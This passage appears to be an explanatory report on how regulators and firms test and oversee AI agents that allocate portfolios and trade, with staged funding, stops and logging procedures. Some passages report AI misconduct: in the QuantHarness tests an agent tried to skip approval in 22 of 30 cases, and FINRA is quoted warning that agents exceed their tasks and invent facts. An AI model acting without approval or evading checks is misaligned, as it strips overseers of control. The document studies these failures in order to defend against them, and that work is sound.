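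Investment advisers have a broader duty to understand the client's goals, give advice that fits them, and put the client's interests first. US law defines an adviser as someone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. Automated advice services already register on this basis. LexBlog asks who the adviser is when an agent gives investment advice: the developer that built it, the platform that runs it, or the firm that licenses it to customers. It expects the SEC to answer case by case through enforcement, with years of litigation to follow.

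Robinhood's comparison with the internet or a friend is useful here because neither normally counts as an adviser. A friend is not paid, and publishers can avoid registration if their advice is impersonal, as the Supreme Court decided for investment newsletters in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The comparison is weak for Robinhood Agents, though no court has ruled on it, because a built-in agent has access to the customer's portfolio, works on that customer's goals, and will usually cost money. It is stronger for a third-party agent that the customer chose and for which Robinhood only processes orders.

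US law on futures and commodity markets prohibits spoofing, a form of market manipulation in which a trader places an order intending to cancel it before it fills. If an agent's own reasoning leads it to repeatedly place and cancel large orders, it is unclear who had the intent. According to LexBlog, the US futures regulator reminded firms in December 2024 that existing rules cover AI, but did not settle this point. Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for the agent's trades, which can settle a dispute between the company and the customer but does not bind a regulator.

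### Recent statements by the SEC and FINRA

The SEC (2026) published its examination priorities for the 2027 fiscal year on 23 October. They list what inspectors will look at and create no new duties. According to Almazora (2026), in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*, inspectors will check whether the products advisers recommend suit the client in their liquidity, costs and projected performance in different market conditions. An adviser who uses a language model's allocation should therefore be ready to show how it would behave in a bad market, and a backtest from one calm year would be poor evidence of that.

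The SEC's 2027 exam priorities refer to AI as "super intelligence", but the term does not describe a more capable class of system. Hunter (2026), in *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities*, traces it to an executive order of 29 September that told federal agencies to use it. InvestmentNews' *SEC 2026 regulatory focus* reported that the SEC planned to check in 2026 whether firms describe their automated tools, trading algorithms and AI accurately and have controls for the risks.

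FINRA discussed agents more directly in its oversight report of 7 December 2026. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) states that a quarter of FINRA's member firms reported using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA warned that agents can go beyond their intended task, build on facts they have invented and leave records that are hard to audit. Its suggested practices include limiting agents' access, keeping detailed logs, establishing clear authority to shut an agent down, and giving agents no access to systems that trade, make payments or change accounts.

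That last suggestion appears to concern agents that firms use in their own work. If so, FINRA wants professionals to keep agents out of trading systems, while customers with no training may connect an agent that trades. One reason for the difference is that a firm's agent could affect thousands of customers, while a customer's agent puts only one account at risk. But the technical faults FINRA describes are the same in both cases.

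US bank regulators have the most developed guidance on testing models, though it is for banks rather than brokers. Their 2011 guidance on model risk called for validation by people who are independent of the model's developers and have the competence and authority to challenge the model. The regulators replaced it in April 2026 with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks can still apply the same principles to a language model, but the new guidance does not explain how to do so.

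### EU rules for algorithms and for AI

EU law sets out a fuller procedure for firms that trade by algorithm. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which requires these firms to count orders as soon as they send them, also covers how they test and release the software. Before using a new or substantially changed algorithm, a firm must test that the algorithm behaves as intended and keeps working in stressed markets. The firm must keep the test environment separate from live trading, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise the release.

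The firm then releases the algorithm within preset limits on, for example, the number of assets, the value of orders and the size of positions. The firm must have a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unfilled orders, and staff must monitor trading in real time. Once a year the risk department writes a report assessing the firm's algorithms and controls, and senior management approves it.

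This yearly assessment includes a stress test, in which the firm checks that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. Unlike PortBench's stress test, this one measures system capacity, so a firm could pass it even if a portfolio would lose half its value in a crash.

These duties apply to investment firms, so a private customer who runs an agent does not have to write a yearly report. They also cover only trading in which a computer decides features of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. They do not cover a model that only proposes an allocation, which a person then reviews and trades by hand. Adding a human reviewer can therefore remove a legal duty to test the algorithm, which makes the quality of the review more important.

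Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject or reverse their output, and stop them. The Act's list of high-risk uses in finance includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not choosing portfolio weights, so Article 14 does not cover portfolio allocation as such. In 2026 the EU moved to postpone the duties for listed uses from August of that year to December 2027, which does not affect unlisted uses. A firm could still adopt Article 14 as a design standard.

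Ordinary EU investment law protects the customer more here. A firm that manages a client's portfolio or gives personal advice must assess whether its decisions suit the client, and using an automated system does not reduce that responsibility. If an EU firm's own agent had put the whole $10,000 into one drug company, the firm would have to explain why that suited the client.

### The UK and Hong Kong

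The FCA set out its position on AI agents on 24 November 2026 in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for meeting the rules (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026), whether the firm built the system or bought it (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026). Firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and which controls it needs in real time and under stress.

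Under the Consumer Duty, firms also have to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers. Firms can easily foresee that an agent will sometimes misread a headline, so a UK firm that offered an agent with no limit on the size of a single holding would have difficulty arguing that the loss in the example was unforeseeable.

The FCA also said that when customers bring their own agents, a firm should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help when something goes wrong. This goes further than Robinhood's terms, which leave the customer to make sure that the agent works as intended.

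Technology companies may also need authorisation, and calling themselves technology providers does not exempt them if their products give financial advice. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that an app that only displays information can later need authorisation if it starts to arrange investments. The FCA expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial information and to back them up with operational safeguards. It still does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, so a UK investor who acts on a chatbot's suggestion has no regulated adviser to complain about.

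The FCA describes several ways consumers can delegate to an agent, including approving each transaction and letting the agent act within preset limits. It also advises them to find out beforehand what protection they have if a transaction goes wrong. O'Hanlon (2026) reported on 30 November, in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, that the regulator wants agents to have clear limits and had outlined good and poor practice for firms. The FCA last updated its collection of examples, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 1 December. The examples help firms interpret their duties but do not set a minimum standard for a portfolio.

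Hong Kong's rules are the most specific about language models. The Securities and Futures Commission, which licenses investment firms there, issued a circular on language models on 12 November 2024. It classes using a language model to give clients investment advice, recommendations or research as high-risk. A firm that does this must validate the model, keep monitoring it, and test whether rewording a prompt changes the output. A person must check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client, and the firm must tell clients that they are dealing with AI and that its answers may be wrong.

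The required check suits the kind of errors that reviewers in the Spanish study found, such as accounts from the wrong company, and would probably catch the misread headline in the example. It is less suited to catching a portfolio that is too concentrated even though every fact behind it is right. The firm would have to catch that under its separate duty to give suitable advice. The circular applies to licensed firms, so a customer who uses a chatbot privately gets none of these checks.

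### Who must test and who must oversee

| Who runs the model or agent | Who must test | Who must oversee | Does an authority certify the strategy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US customer, through a broker | Nobody has to test the agent; brokers with market access review their order controls | The customer, under Robinhood's terms | No; the chief executive certifies only the order controls |
| US investment adviser | The adviser, with no set test | The adviser | No |
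| US bank | The bank, though the 2026 guidance leaves out generative AI | The bank | No |
| EU firm trading by algorithm | The firm, before release and every year | The firm's staff, in real time | No; the firm's own management approves the yearly report |
| UK regulated firm | The firm, with no set test | The firm and its senior managers | No |
| Hong Kong licensed firm giving advice | The firm, before and during use | Senior management, with a person checking output | No |

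These authorities license or authorise firms, but none of them certifies that a strategy is fit for an investor's money. A customer who sees that a broker is "authorised and regulated" may reasonably assume that somebody has examined the agent inside its app, and the FCA's survey suggests that many young investors would make that assumption.

### Do the existing rules go far enough?

Those who think existing rules are enough argue that a firm's duties depend on how it treats its customers, whatever technology it uses. The FCA took this approach in December 2025, when it said it would apply its existing rules on senior managers and the Consumer Duty to agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). UK Finance (2025), which represents British banks and other financial firms, asked regulators to understand the technology before introducing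 new rules, because premature rules could slow useful products. The Knight and Citigroup cases support part of this view. Regulators had broad enough powers to penalise both firms for poor controls without a rule written for the specific fault, but they did so only after the money was lost.

By July 2026 the FCA was calling for tougher AI rules, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). The Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA had launched in January, prompted this call. The review's central concern was the shift from AI that helps customers to AI that acts for them, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026). Another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), expects this shift to raise questions about authorisation, outsourcing and accountability.

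The FCA's two positions are compatible. It can apply existing duties to the firms it regulates, but Parliament decides which activities need authorisation. If a technology company's agent falls outside those activities, the FCA can't extend regulation to cover it without a change in the law.

In the US, the gap in the rules is widest for agents that customers bring themselves. Nobody has a clear duty to test such an agent or to check whether its trades suit the customer. A LexBlog article compares this to cryptocurrency, where regulators and companies spent years in court because the technology did not fit existing legal categories. It suggests that Congress could address the questions directly.

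Brokers can fairly reply that customers have always been free to make bad trades. No law makes a broker test the spreadsheet or newsletter behind a customer's order. If brokers had to vet every agent, most would probably admit only a few or none, and some customers would go back to unofficial connections. Vetting would also go out of date each time a provider updated its model.

But unlike a newsletter, an agent can place hundreds of orders while the customer is asleep. A broker can limit the damage without knowing anything about the model. It could cap daily losses and the size of single holdings, refuse any options order whose largest possible loss exceeds the account's value, and cancel open orders whenever a customer disconnects an agent. The House Democrats asked about similar limits on order size and positions. Such limits would have kept the loss on the drug company well below $6,000,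 but they would not fix a poor strategy and could not prevent the trouble that arises when many agents make the same trade.

US brokers already have to approve an account for options trading, after asking about the customer's experience, finances and goals. They could run a similar check before letting a customer turn off trade approval, and include a question about who bears the loss if the agent makes a mistake.

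## Human oversight from first test to full funding

A customer who passes a broker's check must still decide how to test an agent, how much money to give it and when to stop it. Firms not covered by the EU's rules for algorithms must also decide most of this themselves. The cases so far are a useful guide because each shows where the tested system differed from the one that ran.

### Seven cases compared

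| Case | What somebody had tested | What then differed | Safeguard | What a person could have seen in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dexia, 2011 | Capital in a recession with rising interest rates | Lenders left and rates fell | Missing: a test of funding | €96 billion of short-term borrowing |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Existing controls, in a 2011 review | One server in eight ran old code | Missing: a check of the installation | 97 error emails before the market opened |
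| Two Sigma, 2019–2023 | The models before the edits | An employee altered live models | Missing: control over who could edit | Loose access, which staff had noticed by March 2019 |
| Citigroup, 2022 | Trading controls that a regulator had criticised | A trader typed a value into the wrong field | Worked: hard blocks on single orders. Missing: one on the whole basket | $196 billion on the confirmation screen |
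| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in PortBench | Drawdown in normal markets, 6.56% | The COVID crash | Worked: the stress gate | A 22.19% drawdown in the replay |
| MohammadpourAzari and colleagues' trading rule | 24 stocks | 82 other stocks | Worked: data set aside beforehand | No gain over equal weighting |
| Two machine-learning methods in the crypto trial | 2025 data, with gains of 72 and 63% | The 2026 market | Worked: paper trading | Simulated losses of 9 and 33% |

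Replaying more past crises would not have helped Knight, Two Sigma or Citigroup, because their faults lay in software installation, access rights and order entry, respectively. Dexia needed a different scenario and a test of its cash. All four had a warning that somebody could have acted on, but at Citigroup the person looking at the wrong total was the person who had typed it. These failures are the reason to name an owner, have a second person check the work, and control changes.

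In the last three cases, the weakness appeared before it could cost anyone much money. This is the reason to run a system first with no money, and then with a little, before funding it fully. The table can't show how common these failures are because it includes only cases that became known.

### Approving every allocation

One way to oversee a system is to have a person approve every allocation before the system trades. Rejecting a bad allocation can prevent a loss, and a person may notice errors that nobody thought to write a rule for. In the Spanish study, for example, one model confused Amadeus Fire with Amadeus IT, an error that no mandate would have had a rule against.

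Approval also shows who is responsible. *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), a blog article from CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, describes traditional fund management as a series of decisions made by identifiable people. For any large trade, the firm can find out who approved it, why, and on what assumptions.

Michael Sury, who teaches finance at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks language models should not make investment decisions yet. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, he recalls a student project in which a model-based strategy predicted Nvidia's 2023 rise almost perfectly. The strategy performed much worse when the students tested it on the period just after the model's training cutoff. Sury wants firms to use the models as fast, well-read junior researchers and leave the decisions to people.

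The difficulty is time. Suppose an adviser has ten clients with 73 holdings each and spends two minutes on each holding:

73 × 2 × 10 = 1,460 minutes, or about 24 hours

A full review takes three working days. An adviser could do that once a quarter, but a weekly review would take more than half of one person's working time, and a daily review would take three people who did nothing else. Two minutes is also little time to find a wrong earnings figure, so review has to be selective.

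Some of the 24 hours is spent repeating the same checks. If all ten clients hold the same 73 assets, the adviser needs to check the facts about each asset only once, which takes 146 minutes. Comparing each client's whole allocation with the mandate, at ten minutes per client, brings the total to about four hours.

If the clients hold different assets, the adviser can concentrate on what has changed. Suppose each of ten clients has eight holdings that are new or have moved by more than one percentage point. Checking those takes 160 minutes, and checking three random picks from each client's other 65 holdings takes another hour. The random checks will probably miss a single faulty holding, because three picks have less than a 5 per cent chance of including it. They are better at finding a widespread fault. If 5 per cent of all the unchanged holdings are faulty, the 30 picks have about a 79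 per cent chance of including at least one faulty holding.

### Supervising through the mandate

The alternative is to let the system allocate on its own while people write the mandate, enforce it and deal with exceptions. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (Andrew Ang, Nazym Azimbayev and Andrey Kim, version of 21 September 2026) presents a detailed design of this kind. It starts from the shortage of human attention. An investment committee meets for a few hours each month or quarter, and a chief investment officer can oversee perhaps 10 to 15 departments.

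Their design uses 44 agents to divide money among 18 asset classes:

1. One agent judges the state of the economy.
2. Eighteen agents each forecast the return and volatility of one asset class, and another estimates how the classes move together.
3. Twenty-one agents each build a portfolio by a different method. One of them looks for a method not yet in use, and another tries to differ as much as possible from the rest.
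4. A risk agent reports on every portfolio but has no vote. Each of the 21 agents reviews two others, gives 5 to 1 points to its top five, and takes 2 points from the one it considers worst.
5. The five leading agents revise their portfolios. A final agent combines the 21 methods and writes a memo for the investment committee.

The remaining agent compares past forecasts with what happened and rewrites the other agents' prompts and code.

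People set hard and soft limits. The list of asset classes is a hard limit, and so is a 6 per cent cap on tracking error, which measures how far returns stray from a benchmark of 60 per cent stocks and 40 per cent bonds. The targets for return, volatility (8 to 12 per cent) and drawdown (at most 25 per cent) are soft, so the agents may miss them but must explain why in the memo. In a trial run in March 2026, the recommended portfolio missed two of these targets, with an expected volatility of 7.5 per cent and a simulated drawdown of 25.6 per cent over 1996–2026. The committee would therefore have had two exceptions to discuss as well as the portfolio's 18 weights.

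The case for this design is strong. A committee would rarely have time to commission 42 written reviews of 21 portfolios. Large investors already need a mandate for their human managers, so the agents can work under the same mandate, and people can tighten it to give the agents less freedom. Most trading also already happens without individual approval. According to A-Team Insight, a trade publication, automated systems process a substantial majority of asset managers' orders by number with minimal manual work. On this view, the decision that matters is how to design the system, so the CFA Institute article recommends that firms approve an agent's limits through the same channels as the mandate.

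A July 2026 commentary on the same blog, also titled *The Self Driving Portfolio*, questions whether agents that review each other provide real scrutiny. If an early agent misreads the mandate, every later agent works from the same mistake, and the vote cannot correct it. The commentary also cites research in which reviewing agents tended to endorse what they read, especially when they shared a model. Adding reviewers led to faster agreement but did not improve accuracy.

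In the March run, the winning portfolio received 96 of a possible 100 points. That could reflect its quality or a preference the agents share. Ang and colleagues think shared errors are the risk most likely to worry a chief investment officer, because portfolios from 21 methods could amount to a single bet. Most of the methods run standard optimisation code, which makes the portfolios less alike, but the agents still judge them. Ang and colleagues suggest rerunning the process with a different model family for each category of method. Until someone does, a near-unanimous vote is weak evidence that the agents agreed independently.

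There are plenty of records, but an auditor who read only the votes would misunderstand the allocation. The agents ranked weighting by market value 19th of the 21 methods, yet it received the largest share of the final mix, 11.1 per cent, while the winner of the vote received 3.1 per cent. Ang and colleagues intended this to be possible. The vote screens the candidates, and the final agent then chose a rule that favours portfolios close to the average. A committee should ask why the agent chose that rule.

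The July commentary also predicts that the system will be least reliable in a crisis. The agent that rewrites the others learns from three years of forecast errors. At PortBench's rate of one crisis every 3.7 years, a three-year period has a 44 per cent chance of containing no crisis. Small changes to a prompt can have large effects, and the pressure to make such changes is greatest when the data are noisiest. The commentary cites Voronina and colleagues' study, which is weak support because it covered only one volatile quarter, but the rest of the argument does not depend on it.

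Ang and colleagues address part of this problem by preventing the rewriting agent from changing the mandate and requiring human approval for changes above a set threshold. Smaller changes take effect without approval and can add up. The CFA Institute article warns of a similar drift among people, who widen a limit to reduce the number of overrides and never tighten it again. Someone should therefore measure the total change since the last human approval as well as the size of each change.

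The mandate also cannot guarantee a maximum drawdown, because a 25 per cent limit can only be applied to a simulation beforehand or to losses after they happen. A sensible compromise is for a person to approve every allocation while the system is new. Later, code can check every allocation and a person can approve only the exceptions.

### What professional firms report

Man Group, a hedge fund manager, requires human approval before a strategy trades. Its AlphaGPT system proposes trading signals, writes the code and runs the backtests. In AI Street's *Inside Man Group's AlphaGPT*, the portfolio manager Ziang Fang explains that the system must write out its hypothesis and an economic reason before the backtest, and may not reverse the signal afterwards. People review every step and read the code line by line, and an investment committee sets the thresholds for approval. Once a signal is live,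 the firm compares its results with the research.

Gary Collier, Man Group's technology chief, says in The Transcript Desk's *One of the World’s Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth* that 15 or 20 models that began as AI ideas had passed the human committee by July 2026. He adds that the firm always wants to be able to explain why a trade happened. Man Group describes agents that generate signals, with people deciding which ones may trade. Sury, however, concludes that firms such as Man Group do not let language models generate buy and sell signals autonomously.

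Some other firms require human approval of individual trades. Sury reports that Bridgewater, another hedge fund firm, requires a portfolio manager to sign off on any suggested trade. InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* reports that agents at UBS can execute trades once an adviser has approved them. BNY gives its AI agents, which it calls digital employees, a human manager who trains them and checks their work. In an example of selective review, Aberdeen Investments adopted trading without manual handling in 2023, mainly for index-tracking portfolios and low-value trades, according to The DESK's *Traders see AI everywhere, all at once* (2026).

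Few firms seem ready to go much further. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported on a Bank of England and FCA survey that found limited use of AI for autonomous trading. A month later, *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) described another survey, in which nearly half of firms had generative AI in production.

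*Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders interviewed in November 2026 believed the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships would keep them in work for a while. They have an obvious interest in that view. *AI could shrink trader roles* reports that some of the executives who run trading businesses expect AI to reduce the number of traders, though they may have an interest in lower costs.

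A firm that cuts too many traders may have nobody to take over in a crisis. Eden Simmer, who heads equity trading at the bond manager Pimco, said that when markets become very volatile, traders first switch off the machine and turn to a person (The TRADE's *Human traders remain relevant in an AI-driven world, experts say*). That works only if the person knows the portfolio and is still practiced at trading it.

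AI can also free up time for review. A Man Group executive said that agents had cut the time spent analysing company information by 80 per cent with people still in the loop, according to FIA's *Man Group's Forterre* (2026). The same saving would reduce the adviser's 24 hours to about five, but the adviser would then be reading a model's summary instead of the original documents.

These accounts show what firms find workable, but they are poor evidence of how well the controls perform, because the firms are describing their own controls and give no figures for errors caught or missed. Few banks formally evaluate their human-in-the-loop controls for generative AI, according to a benchmarking study listed by WatersTechnology, and some rely on judgement alone.

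### Before the system trades

The procedure begins by naming one person as owner, who answers for the system and has the authority to turn it off. The owner writes the mandate and marks which limits are hard. Man Group's rule about hypotheses is worth adopting. The owner would write down why the strategy should make money before any backtest, so that nobody can invent a new reason after a good result. The mandate should also name a fallback portfolio and the conditions for withdrawing the system.

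Someone who did not build the system then validates it. The validator should look for what the tests left out, such as a price feed that fails, a form with two similar fields, or a hedge that uses up cash. The CFA Institute article recommends validating the whole decision system, including how it behaves in rare events and near its limits, and not just the model's accuracy.

QuantHarness, which Mao and colleagues published in October 2026, specifies the evidence an agent must supply at each stage. Before writing a strategy, the agent must record how it understood the request, state the trading rules, match each input to a real data source, and plan the calculation. The finished strategy must pass a validation check and then run successfully in a backtest. High returns cannot make up for a failed check. A reviewing agent must also recommend acceptance before the code freezes the strategy.

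Such checks matter because a program can run without errors and still trade by the wrong rule. In Mao and colleagues' tests, strategies from a rival coding tool, Aider, ran in 95 per cent of tasks, but only 79 per cent of tasks met the full standard, which required the strategy to do what was requested and evidence that it did.

The tests also support enforcing approval in code. In one test, the agent could avoid a delay by starting to build its data before it had approval, and it tried this in 22 of 30 cases. QuantHarness blocked all 22 attempts, but all 22 succeeded when the researchers removed the check.

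The validator then freezes the version that passed. In 14 further runs, Mao and colleagues replaced an approved strategy with a changed one just before the freeze. QuantHarness caught every replacement, but every one got through without the identity check. These experiments are good evidence for the controls on development, though they used one language model and strategies that only bought Chinese shares. They ended once the strategy was frozen, so they provide no evidence about live trading.

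After that, the frozen version runs without money on live prices, using the same data feeds and order code it will use later. This stage should last for a set number of decisions. A system that decides daily makes 59 decisions in about 12 weeks. If none is malformed or breaks the mandate, the rate of such faults is probably below 5 per cent, by the same calculation as for the stress windows. A monthly system would need almost five years to make that many decisions, so its owner has to run it on saved prompts as well. Those runs can test whether its decisions are correctly formatted and follow the mandate, but they can't test its forecasts.

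### The first 1 per cent

Suppose an institution plans to put $10 million into a strategy. It starts with 1 per cent, or $100,000, and stops the strategy after a 10 per cent loss:

planned loss = $10 million × 0.01 × 0.10 = $10,000

At full funding, the same stop would allow a loss of $1 million. Neither figure includes slippage. If prices jump past the stop and the strategy sells at a 25 per cent loss, the small trial loses $25,000 and the fully funded strategy loses $2.5 million.

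The stop limits the loss but is a poor test of skill. A strategy with 12 per cent volatility and no expected gain has about a one-in-five chance of triggering a 10 per cent stop-loss within six months. About four out of five worthless strategies would survive the trial, and some good ones would fail through bad luck.

The trial is better at finding practical faults, such as orders that don't fill at the expected prices, fees that don't match the assumptions, or a record of holdings that doesn't agree with the broker's. The team should also rehearse stopping the system, preferably on the practice account, since placing real orders just to cancel them could look like spoofing.

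A trial with small orders understates the market impact of trading at full size. Under the square-root formula for market impact, orders 100 times larger move prices ten times as much. If the trial's orders cost 2 basis points in impact, the same orders at full size would cost 20 basis points. With turnover of 20 per cent a month, the extra 18 basis points would add up to 0.43 per cent a year, or about $43,000 on $10 million. An intermediate stage at 10 per cent of full funding would show part of this increase while the planned loss was still $100,000.

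An institution also has to add up the planned losses across its trials. If it gives 1 per cent stakes to 20 such strategies that all use the same language model, they could all lose money at the same time, so the total planned loss is $200,000.

### Triggers, vetoes and stops

Once the strategy is trading, code checks every allocation and passes some of them to a person. An interview about electronic trading from Alpha Events, a conference organiser, lists large exposures, unusual market dislocations and policy limits as matters that still need experienced judgement. For the adviser with ten clients, a first set of triggers might be:

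- a new asset, or a change of more than 5 percentage points in any weight;
- a draft that code had to change by more than 5 per cent of the portfolio to meet the limits;
- two runs of the frozen version that differ by more than 5 points;
- a missing or stale price;
- a drawdown of half the permitted maximum;
- a market move larger than any in the test windows.

The numbers are guesses that the adviser should adjust after a few months. Triggers that never fire are probably too loose, and if they fire every day, the adviser will stop reading the alerts. The CFA Institute article also suggests that committees track how often an agent operates close to its limits, which can reveal a problem before the agent exceeds one.

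Triggers that depend on the market will fire for all clients on the same day. After a sharp fall, the adviser could have 24 hours of checking to do in one morning. The mandate therefore needs a default for allocations that nobody has had time to review, such as blocking all purchases while letting the system make small sales that reduce risk. The adviser can then start with the clients closest to their loss limits.

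Anyone on the team can stop the system, but restarting it should require the owner and a second person who did not build it, because the pressure to resume trading is strongest just after a stop. A reviewer who vetoes an allocation records the error or breach of the mandate behind the veto. Ang and colleagues suggest a similar rule requiring committees to record a response to each exception in the memo. This makes it harder to approve the memo without reading it, although a committee could still enter the same perfunctory response every time.

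### Records, retests and withdrawal

A log is useful only if people can find things in it. Mao and colleagues had a language model search 44 development records for specific evidence. The model found all of the evidence and could replay all 44 decisions when the files were arranged by stage and linked to each other. It found 43 per cent and could replay none when the same files were in no order, and it found 28 per cent when it had only the final files. The test favoured QuantHarness's own format, because the model had to return an exact location and a matching hash. Still, an investor who wants to know why the system made a particular purchase clearly needs more than a folder of saved prompts.

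Auditors should see the full log, but the agent should not. When Mao and colleagues left rejected decisions in the agent's input, the agent relied on invalid information in 11 of 30 runs, but it never did so when it received only the current decisions.

Any change to the model, prompt, tools or limits requires retesting, and larger changes should mean larger cuts in the amount of money the system controls. A system with a new language model could go back to 1 per cent, while a corrected spelling in the memo template needs only a rerun of the saved cases. If the change alters what the strategy is meant to do, the owner should rewrite the mandate first. QuantHarness similarly requires an agent to change the written specification before the code.

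Withdrawal needs its own conditions, because a stop is temporary and people may keep waiting instead of deciding whether to withdraw the system. The owner should withdraw it if the provider retires the model, the approval expires, the same fault returns after a repair, or nobody is available to monitor it. A poor quarter is weak grounds for withdrawal unless the loss has used up the mandate's loss budget, because it takes longer than a quarter to tell luck from skill. After withdrawal, the money moves to the fallback portfolio on a schedule written in advance, since selling everything at once could be very expensive.

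### Evidence, judgement and the size of the account

| Step | What it rests on | Individual with $10,000 | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and mandate | Judgement, supported by past failures | The investor, with one page of limits | A named manager, with limits that reflect duties to clients |
| Independent validation | Past failures and rules for firms | A knowledgeable friend or paid adviser | A separate team that can refuse |
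| Frozen version | Experiments on changed models, prompts and files | Saved prompt, settings and model name | File checks and restricted editing |
| Run without money | Trials in which backtested gains vanished | Three months on a practice account | Live feeds and the real order code |
| Small funded trial | Arithmetic for the loss, judgement for the share | $500 | 1 per cent, then 10 |
| Review triggers | Judgement | Approve every allocation | Triggers in code, with enough staff for a crisis |
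| Veto and stop | Past failures for stops, mixed evidence for vetoes | Broker's controls, tried out beforehand | Anyone can stop, two people restart |
| Logs | One experiment on 44 records | Dated copies of each allocation and reason | Linked records that an auditor can replay |
| Retesting | Experiments on updates | Rerun a few saved prompts | Full set of cases and crisis replays |
| Withdrawal | Judgement | Move to a chosen index fund | Written schedule and notice to clients |

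The evidence best supports freezing the model version and running it without real money. The specific numbers have the least support, since no study shows that a first stake of 1 per cent is better than 3 per cent, or that a 5-point change is the right trigger. An institution can improve these guesses by planting errors and counting how many the triggers catch, but an individual investor will see too few decisions to learn much.

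Institutions also have less freedom to accept the remaining risk than an individual gambling $500 of their own, because the money belongs to clients. Senior traders on a 2026 conference panel warned that obligations to clients must remain the governing constraint as firms automate (Barnes, 2026, *Buy-side traders say AI’s promise is tempered by fiduciary responsibility*).

For the individual, the larger problem is cost. A 10 per cent stop on a $500 trial limits the planned loss to $50, but a $10 monthly data subscription costs that much in five months. Even if the agent earns 1 percentage point a year more than an index fund on the full $10,000, the extra $100 is less than the $120 annual subscription, and an hour of oversight a month adds 12 hours of work. At that size, an investor who finds the procedure too much trouble is probably right, and should buy the index fund.
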